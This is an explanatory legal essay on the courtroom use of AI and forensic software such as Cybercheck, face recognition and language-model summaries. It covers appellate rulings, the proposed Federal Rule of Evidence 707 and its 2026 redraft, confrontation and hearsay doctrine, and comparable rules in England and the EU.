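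The first two rows of the table show how a conviction can stand without any judge deciding whether the software works. Black's lawyers did not challenge Mosher's evidence at trial, so on appeal Black had to show plain error, meaning that the mistake had affected the verdict. In *State v. Black* (2024), the Ohio Court of Appeals assumed "without deciding" that the testimony was improper, and upheld the conviction because of the other evidence. Black had left a party with the driver of the car that the gunman used, had come back with him, and had then evaded police for 19 months.

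That is a respectable case, but no witness or camera had placed Black in the car, and police found none of his DNA there. Mosher's report was the only direct evidence that he was at the junction when somebody shot the 18-year-old victim. It is hard to know how much weight the jury gave the report.

Mahdi also argued that his lawyer had failed him by not asking for a *Daubert* hearing on Mosher's evidence. The Ohio Court of Appeals rejected this argument in *State v. Mahdi* (2023) because there was no reasonable probability that a hearing would have changed the verdict. Ordinary phone company records had already placed Mahdi's phone near the barbershop where the murder took place, and the survivor had picked out his photograph.

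Rankin's lawyers challenged the evidence and asked for the software, and in June 2023 the judge ordered prosecutors to hand it over with its algorithms and data. Prosecutors said that they did not have the algorithms and could not get them, so the judge excluded the report. But the judge had also used Google to try to reproduce the findings, and had put images from the search in the ruling. In *State v. Rankin* (2024), the Ohio Court of Appeals held that a trial court may not investigate the facts itself, and sent the case back for a decision under the discovery rules. Trying to reproduce the findings was sensible, since Mosher claimed that any skilled investigator could reproduce his results, but an expert witness should have done it so that both sides could ask questions about it.

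In the Carr brothers' case, a different judge gave prosecutors 48 hours to supply the software, then excluded the Cybercheck evidence. In *State v. Carr* (2024), the Ohio Court of Appeals found the exclusion too severe. The defence had waited until two weeks before trial to ask for a court order, nobody had sent Mosher a subpoena, and the judge could have postponed the trial.

Ohio prosecutors must disclose relevant items that are "reasonably available" to them. The judges left open whether that includes a private company's code, a question that will matter for other products. But only law enforcement can buy Cybercheck, and the court said there was an argument for treating the company as an arm of the state. If it were one, prosecutors could no longer answer a request for the code by saying they didn't have it.

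The New York judge excluded the Cybercheck evidence because prosecutors had not shown that the tool was reliable or well accepted. Colorado prosecutors dropped the charges after Canadian prosecutors told them about Mosher's testimony. A connection is likely, but the Colorado prosecutors gave no reason and the file is sealed.

State police in New York also relied on Cybercheck when they charged Edward Holley in 2023 with a murder committed 20 years earlier. *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police* (Gomez, 2024) reported that the police knew local prosecutors had concerns about the tool. The special prosecutor who took over the case said she had not relied on it.

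### The Daubert factors

Only one court had begun a *Daubert* hearing on Cybercheck by the time of WIRED's investigation. In January 2024 Mosher testified in Cerna's case in Midland County, Texas, about a report that placed Cerna's profile near a wireless printer close to the crime scene. Prosecutors withdrew the report before the defence could cross-examine him, because nobody could find the printer. So no judge has applied the *Daubert* factors to Cybercheck with full evidence, though much of that evidence is public.

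Police could easily have tested Cybercheck by using it to locate volunteers on past dates when their movements were known, but nobody appears to have published such a test. Repeating a particular search is much harder, because the software did not record where it found its data or how it connected one item to another.

Peer review is the simplest factor to answer, since the university that Mosher named says there was none.

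The error rate is more confusing. Mosher testified that in about 2,900 searches for a person's location, Cybercheck had been wrong once. That is an accuracy of 99.97%. If the reports were really 98.2% accurate, the highest of the three figures above, he should have expected about 52 errors:

2,900 × (1 − 0.982) ≈ 52

So either the percentage on a report was not the chance that the location was right, or the company was missing most of its mistakes. It would normally learn of one only if a customer checked and complained, as some did. Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation served a warrant on an email provider for an account in a report, and the provider replied that the address had never existed. Detectives in Aurora, Colorado, visited a house where Cybercheck had located a router, but the resident of more than 20 years had never had one by that name.

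There were few standards to check the software against. Mosher testified that keeping everything it examined would be unrealistic because it amounted to "zettabytes of data". A zettabyte is a million petabytes, and the search in the fatal robbery case covered 1.1 petabytes, according to the defence filing. Even if keeping that much was impractical, the company could have saved the steps of the calculation and the few pages that supported each conclusion.

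On general acceptance, WIRED's experts did not accept the method, and the New York judge found that prosecutors had not shown that anyone in the relevant field did.

Some evidence supports the company. Cybercheck placed an abducted girl and her mother in Oregon, and Illinois police later learned that they had lived there. But finding the right state is a much weaker result than finding the right street corner at the right minute, and the police could not use the report to get a search warrant because it contained no supporting evidence. Aurora police called the tool "beneficial" in two of five cases. Global Intelligence says that investigators and outside analysts verify its findings before a prosecution goes ahead.

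### Trade secrets and DNA software

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Mosher said he would not "blindly send" his software to defence experts, even under a protective order, though in one case he had offered to meet experts for several days and show them how it worked. Malarcik says that experts who saw some code found a couple of hundred lines that searched public websites, although Mosher had testified that there were a million lines.

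Courts had already dealt with similar claims about software that interprets DNA mixtures. When a sample contains DNA from several people, these programs calculate a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(DNA data | the suspect contributed) / P(DNA data | an unrelated person did instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means the data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if they did not. The result depends on how the program models missing and overlapping traces, so defence lawyers have asked to see the code.

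Defendants seeking source code have had mixed success. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), the New York Court of Appeals upheld the use of a program called TrueAllele and rejected the defendant's argument that his right to confront witnesses entitled him to its source code. A year earlier, in *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey appeal court had ordered access to the same program's code under a protective order so that the defence could prepare for a *Frye* hearing. At ten lines an hour, one person would take about eight and a half years to read TrueAllele's roughly 170,000 lines. In a few days of supervised viewing, like those Mosher offered, an expert could read only a small part of a million lines.

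Reading a program's code can reveal things that ordinary testing misses. In 2016 a federal judge in Manhattan ordered New York City's medical examiner to give the defence the code for its own program, FST. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that it dropped some data from its calculations without telling the user. In 2020 New York's highest court held that a trial judge should have held a *Frye* hearing on FST. Open Casebook's *Special Topics in Forensics* reprints the ruling. Courts have also rejected DNA results in cases where secrecy was not in dispute. ECBAWM, the law firm that defended Oral Nicholas Hillary, describes in *Unreliable DNA Testing Rejected in Upstate Murder Trial* (2016) how a judge excluded results from the program STRmix for lack of validation.

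TrueAllele did better mainly because scientists had tested it on samples whose contributors they knew. In *People v. Holley*, which the Orange County Court decided in February 2025, Holley's lawyers argued that the DNA samples were too small and too mixed for the program. The judge could answer by comparing the samples with those used in the tests. The smaller sample contained 210 picograms of DNA, and the program had given accurate results with as little as 15.6. Laboratories had independently conducted four of the roughly 25 validation studies. The judge admitted the results without a hearing. Nobody could have checked the Cybercheck report in the same investigation this way, because there were no tests to compare it with.

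Ending the secrecy would therefore have solved only part of the problem. An expert who has a DNA program can rerun it on the same laboratory data, but Cybercheck's data were gone. The complete source code would have shown how Cybercheck reached conclusions in general, but not why it placed Mendoza on that street.

### Why the evidence got so far

Global Intelligence offered police free trial searches, and satisfied officers recommended it to other agencies. Its reports tended to arrive when detectives already had a suspect. The police supplied a name, a place and a date, and the software placed that person there on that date. Brad Gessner, chief counsel to the Summit County prosecutor, defended the evidence by saying that in the cases that went to trial, detectives had found some of the same things themselves. This agreement is weak support for the evidence if the software can produce the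 same answer for the wrong date.

Gessner says his office consulted the Bureau of Criminal Investigation's cybercrime unit, which thought the idea made sense and would have liked to have the technology. The unit was judging a description of the tool and had not tested it. Lisa Borden, the Texas prosecutor, said she was curious about the new technology and wanted to "see how far we can get". Leaving the tool's reliability to be examined at trial works only if the defence has the time and money to challenge the evidence, and nobody challenged it in Black's and Mahdi's trials.

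Most of the useful checks required little work. A prosecutor could have phoned the University of Saskatchewan about the peer review and the Canadian prosecutors about Mosher's testimony. A network engineer could have explained in a few minutes why a router's connections are not on the public web, and a detective could have looked for the printer. The office could also have spent $309 to ask Cybercheck to place a suspect at the scene on a night when he was in the county jail. The answer might have taken weeks, since one search in Akron ran for 21 days, but submitting the request would have taken minutes.

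## Proposed US Rule 707 and the admission of machine analyses

Adam Mosher, Cybercheck's founder, presented its findings to Ohio juries and had to answer questions on the stand. If a detective instead typed a suspect's name into the portal and read the report to a federal jury, no rule would clearly require anyone to show that the software works. Since 2023 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has been considering whether to propose one.

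### The witness who pressed the button

Under Rule 702, which covers expert testimony, if a forensic examiner relies on an AI tool, the judge must find the tool reliable before the jury hears the examiner's opinion. Furman's May 2026 report describes two ways around that check. A party can call a lay witness, such as somebody who "pressed the button" on a face search and does not know how the system works. A party can also offer the output without a witness, because Rule 902(13) accepts a written certificate that an electronic process produced it.

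The certificate shows where the output came from, not whether it is right. Rule 901(b)(9), which covers the output of a process or system, mentions accuracy but sets a low standard. If one study finds a tool accurate and three better studies find that it isn't, the output passes Rule 901 because a reasonable jury could believe the first study. A judge applying Rule 702 would have to weigh all four and would probably exclude it. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses the criticism that Rule 901(b)(9) confuses authentication with reliability. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, has warned that repealing it could make simple machine output harder to authenticate.

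Rule 701 bars lay witnesses from giving opinions based on technical knowledge. It may not keep out a program's answer, because an officer who repeats that answer can say the opinion isn't the officer's own. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no rule squarely stops a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it.

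### The 2025 text and the 2026 redraft

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted in May 2025 to seek comments on a new Rule 707, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), and the judiciary published the text that August. The proposed rule covered "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert witness. If Rule 702 would have applied to the same evidence from a witness, the court could admit it only if it met that rule's four conditions. The text exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments". The version in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* has "basic" instead of "simple", and neither word makes clear whether a breath-testing machine qualifies.

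In May 2026, after reading the comments, the committee settled on a longer draft.

| Part | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|
| Scope | A product of artificial intelligence, offered without an expert witness, that Rule 702 would cover if a witness testified to it |
| Conditions | It must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods and reflect a reliable application of them |
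| Expert | The party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence |
| Exception | In "exceptional circumstances" the judge may accept other proof of reliability |
| Notice | The other side must get reasonable notice and a fair chance to respond |
| Exemption | Facts a court may accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps |
| Definition | A machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set |

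The committee considered three versions. One always required an expert to satisfy the judge. Another also required an expert at trial, which would have made Rule 707 nearly the same as Rule 702. The committee preferred the version in the table, which does not always require an expert, so a tool with convincing validation tests and a low error rate might qualify without one. Under this version, a judge could approve the output based on an expert's evidence, and the jury could then see it with no expert to question. Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who advised the committee, assumed that an affidavit might be enough to "provide" an expert.

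A note attached to the draft lists what judges should usually consider:

- whether the training data and other inputs suit the people involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case
- what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether independent bodies have evaluated the system, and whether they and the other side can get access to it
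- whether the other side has received information comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose

The note adds that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. An expert can overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and showing, for instance through validation studies, that it makes few errors. Nobody can fully explain how a face recognition network or a language model reached a particular answer, so judges would decide most disputes on the validation studies.

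A study has to be fairly large to support a low error rate. If a tool's true error rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent tests without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, testers need enough clean tests to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of 1%, this gives 299 tests without an error, and for 0.1% about 3,000. The tests also have to resemble the case, or the result is weak evidence about it.

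### A face match offered by an officer

If an officer testified that a face search on a still from a shop camera returned the defendant as a match, Rule 707 would probably apply, because comparing faces in a forensic laboratory is expert work. Prosecutors seldom offer such testimony, since police usually treat a match as a lead, but nothing in the federal rules clearly bars it.

The judge would need to know how often the software misses the culprit when he is in the gallery, and how often it returns a wrong face when he isn't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the culprit is in the gallery, the software finds him 90% of the time if he is, and it displays at most one face. It then returns the culprit in 45% of searches. In the other 55%, it returns a wrong face at some rate w.

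chance that the returned face is the culprit's = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.55w)

| Wrong faces when the culprit isn't found (w) | Chance that the returned face is right |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 100% (the software always displays its best candidate) | 45% |

The first row uses the error rate at the strict threshold in NIST's tests on good mugshots, and the last describes a system with no threshold. A prosecutor could truthfully call the software in either row one of the best in the world. The judge therefore learns little from general accuracy, and the check on similar circumstances matters most.

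Some of the evidence exists. NIST has independently tested many companies' algorithms, and the National Physical Laboratory's work on the British system shows that testers can measure errors separately by race and sex. Neither body's results can replace a test on poor stills with a particular force's gallery, threshold and staff, and no American department seems to have a published test of that combination. To be confident that the rate of wrong matches for Black women is below 1%, testers would need 299 searches with no wrong match, using comparable pictures of Black women who were not in the gallery.

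The test should include the staff, because an analyst usually chooses from the software's list. Howard and colleagues found that people accept weaker resemblances when a computer has reported a match, so the error rate of the software alone isn't the error rate of the whole process that produced the testimony.

Reproducing the search is easier. The same version of a program normally converts the same picture into the same numbers, but police add photographs to the gallery every day. They would have to record the threshold and keep roughly what the New Jersey court ordered prosecutors to hand over in *State v. Arteaga*, so a department that complied with that ruling would already have most of those records. A match from a sharp, front-facing picture at a strict threshold could meet the redraft's conditions if an expert explained it, but one from a dim ceiling camera probably couldn't.

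### A summary of 200,000 messages

An officer might testify that a case-file assistant read the 200,000 messages on a phone and concluded that the defendant ran a drug network. Few defence lawyers could check that conclusion by reading every message, which would take about 556 hours, or 14 weeks of full-time work, at ten seconds a message.

Prosecutors might argue that Rule 707 doesn't apply because Rule 1006 already lets a party prove the content of voluminous records with a summary, as long as the other side can examine the originals. An ordinary witness such as a paralegal can often prepare one. At the committee's May meeting, Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, said that a program that makes a mirror copy of a phone may need no expert, but a tool that finds patterns in the copy or infers relationships is doing an expert's job. A language model may put a count, such as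 43 messages mentioning a price, in the same paragraph as an inference, such as the defendant being in charge, so a judge would have to go through the summary sentence by sentence.

If the rule did apply, the prosecution would need two error rates. The first is the share of the summary's statements that the messages don't support, which anyone can measure in the case itself by opening the message linked to each statement. The second is the share of important messages that the summary leaves out, which is much harder to measure.

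A test of omissions requires messages whose importance is already known. Testers could take phone data from closed cases, add 300 messages that would help a defendant, such as alibis and denials, and count how many the assistant reports. If it missed 30, its omission rate for such messages would be about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 14%. Any short summary of 200,000 messages leaves out nearly all of them, so a fair test would ask the assistant for evidence against the summary's conclusion and score the reply.

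No such study appears to exist for any commercial product, and Khatiwala and colleagues assumed perfect recall instead of measuring it.

A summary may also be impossible to reproduce. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and companies replace models often. Unless the vendor keeps the exact version and the police keep the prompt, the defence can't run the request again. If both survive, running the request 20 times would be useful. If the claim that the defendant was in charge appeared in only 12 of the 20 summaries, the jury would have heard a result that depended partly on chance. Even if it appeared in all 20, it could still be wrong.

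| Check in the draft note | Face match | Summary of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable training data and inputs | Results by race and sex exist for some systems | Developers rarely disclose training data; slang is a risk |
| Validation in similar circumstances | Good for clear photographs, thin for poor stills | None published for omissions |
| Records and reproducibility | Feasible if police keep the search file | Feasible only if the vendor also keeps the model |
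| Independent evaluation and access | NIST tests many algorithms; defence access is limited | Small academic studies; some vendors sell to defenders |
| Information for the defence | Required in *Arteaga* | No settled rule |

On present evidence, a judge applying the redraft should exclude the inference that the defendant ran the network. Prosecutors would lose little, because they could still show the jury the most revealing messages and, if those needed interpreting, call an investigator whom the defence could question.

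### The arguments over the rule

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held hearings on 15 and 29 January 2026 and received 59 written comments by its deadline of 16 February. Three supported the rule as proposed, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Late comments brought the total to more than 70, according to the committee's agenda book (2026).

The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association argued that parties are already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Owens said federal defenders were seeing this in their own cases. Because the rule places the burden on the party offering the evidence, it matters most for defendants who can't pay for an expert. In the two Akron trials where juries heard Cybercheck evidence, nobody challenged it. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, arguing that AI output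 often works like expert testimony and that parties shouldn't be able to use it to avoid the safeguards that apply to human experts.

Some commenters worried that Rule 707 would create a recognised way to offer AI evidence without an expert. Roth replied, in a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, that "the status quo already allows this." The redraft goes further to address this concern by requiring an expert.

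Opponents say the courts don't need the rule, and the American Bar Association considers it redundant, according to LexVisio (2026), a directory of expert witnesses. The strongest argument for that view is that judges can already treat an officer's testimony as a disguised expert opinion, or exclude the output if its value is too small to justify the confusion it would cause. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, made a similar point about Rule 611, which gives judges control over how parties present evidence. She said the department would prefer to have no Rule 707 and that the problem had yet to appear in court. One witness at the January hearings had looked for a case in which a party offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert and found none, according to testimony collected by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules.

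The lack of reported cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because trial judges often rule on evidence orally, most defendants plead guilty, and a defence lawyer who doesn't object leaves no ruling to find. But the Justice Department has a point that the rule would have little reach, since the rules of evidence largely don't apply to grand juries, arrest warrants or sentencing hearings. Rule 707 would not have helped Alain Vizcay Osorio, the man jailed after a wrong face match in Kentucky, because his case never reached trial.

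Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that supports free enterprise, looked up "machine" in a legal dictionary and concluded that, taken literally, the rule would cover a computer printout. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, also called the rule too broad, according to the law firm Proskauer. Roth proposed "computer-generated conclusions" instead, which would exclude emails, faxes and plain phone extractions.

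The switch to "artificial intelligence" deals with printouts, but the term's definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, which could include an old-fashioned breath test that estimates blood alcohol with a fixed formula. The definition comes from a 2020 statute and differs from the one the Justice Department uses. The committee also deleted the exemption for simple instruments, so a prosecutor with a breath test might have to ask the judge to accept its reliability as beyond dispute. Shapiro objected that judges would differ on which technologies deserve that, and Roth expected a period of transition before courts agreed. Roth's wording seems better than either draft because it depends on what the output is used to prove, so it would not go out of date as technology changed.

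Other commenters wanted standards written for machines instead of the language of Rule 702. One, quoted at the January hearings, asked for a rule "custom-made for its purpose" rather than a reference to Rule 702. Capra replied that courts would then apply different tests to the same output depending on whether an expert presented it. The redraft resolves the complaint about cross-references by setting out the four conditions in full, but it keeps wording meant for human experts and puts all the checks suited to software in the note.

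The rule would apply to defendants too. The law firm Steptoe gives the example of a fraud defendant who offers an AI-produced accounting report to show that the government's theory doesn't fit the data. That defendant would ordinarily need an expert, and many defendants can't afford one without help from the court. Roth asked for an exception to the notice requirement when a party has good reason for being late, because defendants may not know before trial that they need an expert.

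### Where the project stands

The committee agreed on 7 May 2026 that the redraft differed so much from the published text that it would need another round of public comment. It decided to hear from engineers and trial lawyers before starting one. In June its parent body, the Standing Committee, also took no action, according to Proskauer.

Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule would not take effect for more than three years. The committee's timetable supports that estimate. According to its minutes, a rule published in the summer of 2026 could take effect no earlier than 1 December 2028, so one published in the summer of 2027 would have to wait until at least December 2029. A vendor could replace its language model several times before then, which is a good reason not to name particular technologies in the rule.

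The committee held its symposium on 15 October in Boston and considered Rule 707 together with Rule 901(c), the draft rule on deepfakes. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the symposium's purpose as deciding whether either rule is necessary and, if so, how to write it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Meta had both warned that deepfakes could cause difficulty in court. The two drafts overlap because a deepfake detector's score is itself a product of AI, so a party who offered the score without an expert would have to satisfy Rule 707.

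Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. The Standing Committee, which would have to approve any new publication, next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. For now, the redraft and its note are only a guide for federal judges, though judges can already ask the same questions under the existing rules.

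### Cross-examining a program

The Sixth Amendment gives a criminal defendant the right to confront the witnesses against him. Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors generally can't use a testimonial statement (roughly, one made to serve as evidence) unless the person who made it testifies, or is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to question them. The Supreme Court has applied this rule to laboratory reports.

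In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the analyst who had tested suspected drugs no longer worked for the state laboratory, so prosecutors called a different analyst, who gave his own opinion based on her notes. The Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that the notes only explained his opinion, because the opinion had no support unless the notes were true. It left the Arizona courts to decide whether the notes were testimonial. Lower courts now disagree on whether an expert may rely on an absent analyst's report without describing it to the jury. Most appear to think not, according to a survey described in Furman's report.

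The hearsay and confrontation rules protect defendants from statements by people who do not testify. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court considered a Google Earth image with a marker that the program had placed automatically from GPS coordinates. The court held that the marker was not hearsay and raised no confrontation problem, because no person had made the statement. Other federal appeals courts have reasoned the same way about data from laboratory machines.

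If a human examiner reports for the prosecution that two faces match, the defendant can insist on questioning the examiner, but if a program produces the same conclusion, the defendant may have nobody to question except the person who ran it. This creates an odd incentive to automate, because a laboratory that replaces an analyst's judgement with a program's could reduce the defendant's rights without making the judgement any more reliable.

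Cross-examination would be a poor way to test software. It exposes a witness's bad memory, bias or evasions, while the comparable weaknesses in a program show up when somebody runs it again on different material. The draft note partly reflects this, suggesting that the defence could challenge AI output with reports, data and expert evidence, or by showing that the system has given inconsistent answers. It also recommends that judges consider telling jurors that machine output can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it.

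Showing that a language model's outputs are inconsistent could be an effective way to challenge them. Suppose the prosecution offered a summary of the phone belonging to Reed, the invented burglary suspect, and the defence ran the same request 20 more times. If only seven of the new summaries mentioned his message from the hospital, the jury would learn how easily a summary could omit his alibi. The defence would need access to the same model and data, but the redraft makes access only one of several things for the judge to consider. Making access a condition of admission in criminal cases would do more for defendants than an instruction to the jury.

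A summary can also hide people whom the defendant has a right to question. If the case file includes a neighbour's statement to police, the model may work it into a sentence about who was at the warehouse. The statement is testimonial, and a prosecutor who offered the summary would be putting it before the jury without the neighbour testifying. After *Smith*, the prosecutor would find it hard to argue that the statement is there only to explain the model's conclusion. Messages between friends are usually not testimonial but may still be hearsay, while the defendant's own messages are generally admissible against him. A paragraph that mixes all three can't go to the jury until somebody traces each sentence to its source.

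### AI output as hearsay

In an article forthcoming in the Harvard Law Review, Bellin proposes using hearsay law to address non-experts who repeat what an AI concluded. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it asserts is true, and courts exclude it unless an exception applies. Bellin thinks that American evidence rules are otherwise mostly adequate, because experts must already show that their AI tools are reliable and courts have ways to deter and detect forgeries.

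Treating AI output as hearsay would be a simple way to close that gap. An officer could not repeat ChatGPT's opinion of the defendant's guilt in court, just as he could not repeat a stranger's. A party who wanted to use the output would normally have to call an expert who satisfied Rule 702. Judges and lawyers already apply the hearsay rule every day, so they would not have to learn new requirements.

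The committee considers hearsay law a poor fit for AI output because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This objection is not very strong, since hearsay law already excludes many statements by people who have died and can't be cross-examined either. The practical difficulties are more serious. The federal rules define a statement as something a person says, writes or does, so the committee would have to amend that definition without turning every timestamp and phone bill into hearsay. It would also need to define AI, the problem that has held up Rule 707, and decide how to handle the exception for routine business records, which might admit the output of a tool that a police department runs every day.

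A hearsay rule would not give defendants a constitutional right to confront the software, since courts decide separately who counts as a witness. Even so, Bellin's approach handles the crudest cases, in which an officer simply quotes a chatbot, better than Rule 707 does. Rule 707 is the better fit for a tool that has passed serious tests, because it gives the judge criteria to apply.

### What the states have done

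State courts handle most American criminal cases, and many states copy the federal rules. Bellin reports that states have been unable to agree on a solution, and none appears to have adopted a general reliability rule for AI output offered without an expert. Existing laws address narrower problems. Louisiana amended its civil procedure code in 2025 to require lawyers to use reasonable diligence to check that evidence is authentic before they offer it. That requirement is aimed at fakes, not at genuine output that is wrong. Washington State and Maryland restrict what police may do with face matches, and California requires police to keep the first AI draft of a report. Each of these laws could give a judge useful records, but none sets a standard for how accurate a tool must be. The committee that reviews Vermont's evidence rules put proposed Rule 707 on its agenda in 2026, according to a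 notice from the Vermont Judiciary.

### England and the European Union

Unlike proposed Rule 707, English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the party offering a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section, partly because it was hard to satisfy for ordinary records, leaving the common law presumption. The Post Office and other prosecutors then relied on Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, to convict sub-postmasters of stealing money that in many cases had never gone missing. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with the system. To rebut the presumption, a defendant needed evidence of faults in software that only the Post Office and its supplier could examine, and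 the Post Office failed to disclose what it knew about those faults. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in one 2021 judgment, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption. It proposed to leave out of any change material that a device merely records, such as text messages and breathalyser readings, which is close to the distinction Owens drew between a copied phone and an analysed one. Horizon was conventional accounting software, so a rule limited to AI, like the American redraft, might not have protected the sub-postmasters.

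The EU's AI Act regulates these tools before they reach a courtroom. It classes as high-risk any AI system intended to help police or prosecutors evaluate the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation or prosecution. Developers of such systems must manage risks, check the quality of training data, document and test accuracy, and build in automatic logging. They must also design the systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias. The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system is exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't profile people, and the maker of a case-file assistant might claim that it only prepares material for a detective. Police must keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law sets a different period, but a serious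 criminal case can take longer than that to reach trial. The Act doesn't govern whether a court may admit the output, which each member state decides.
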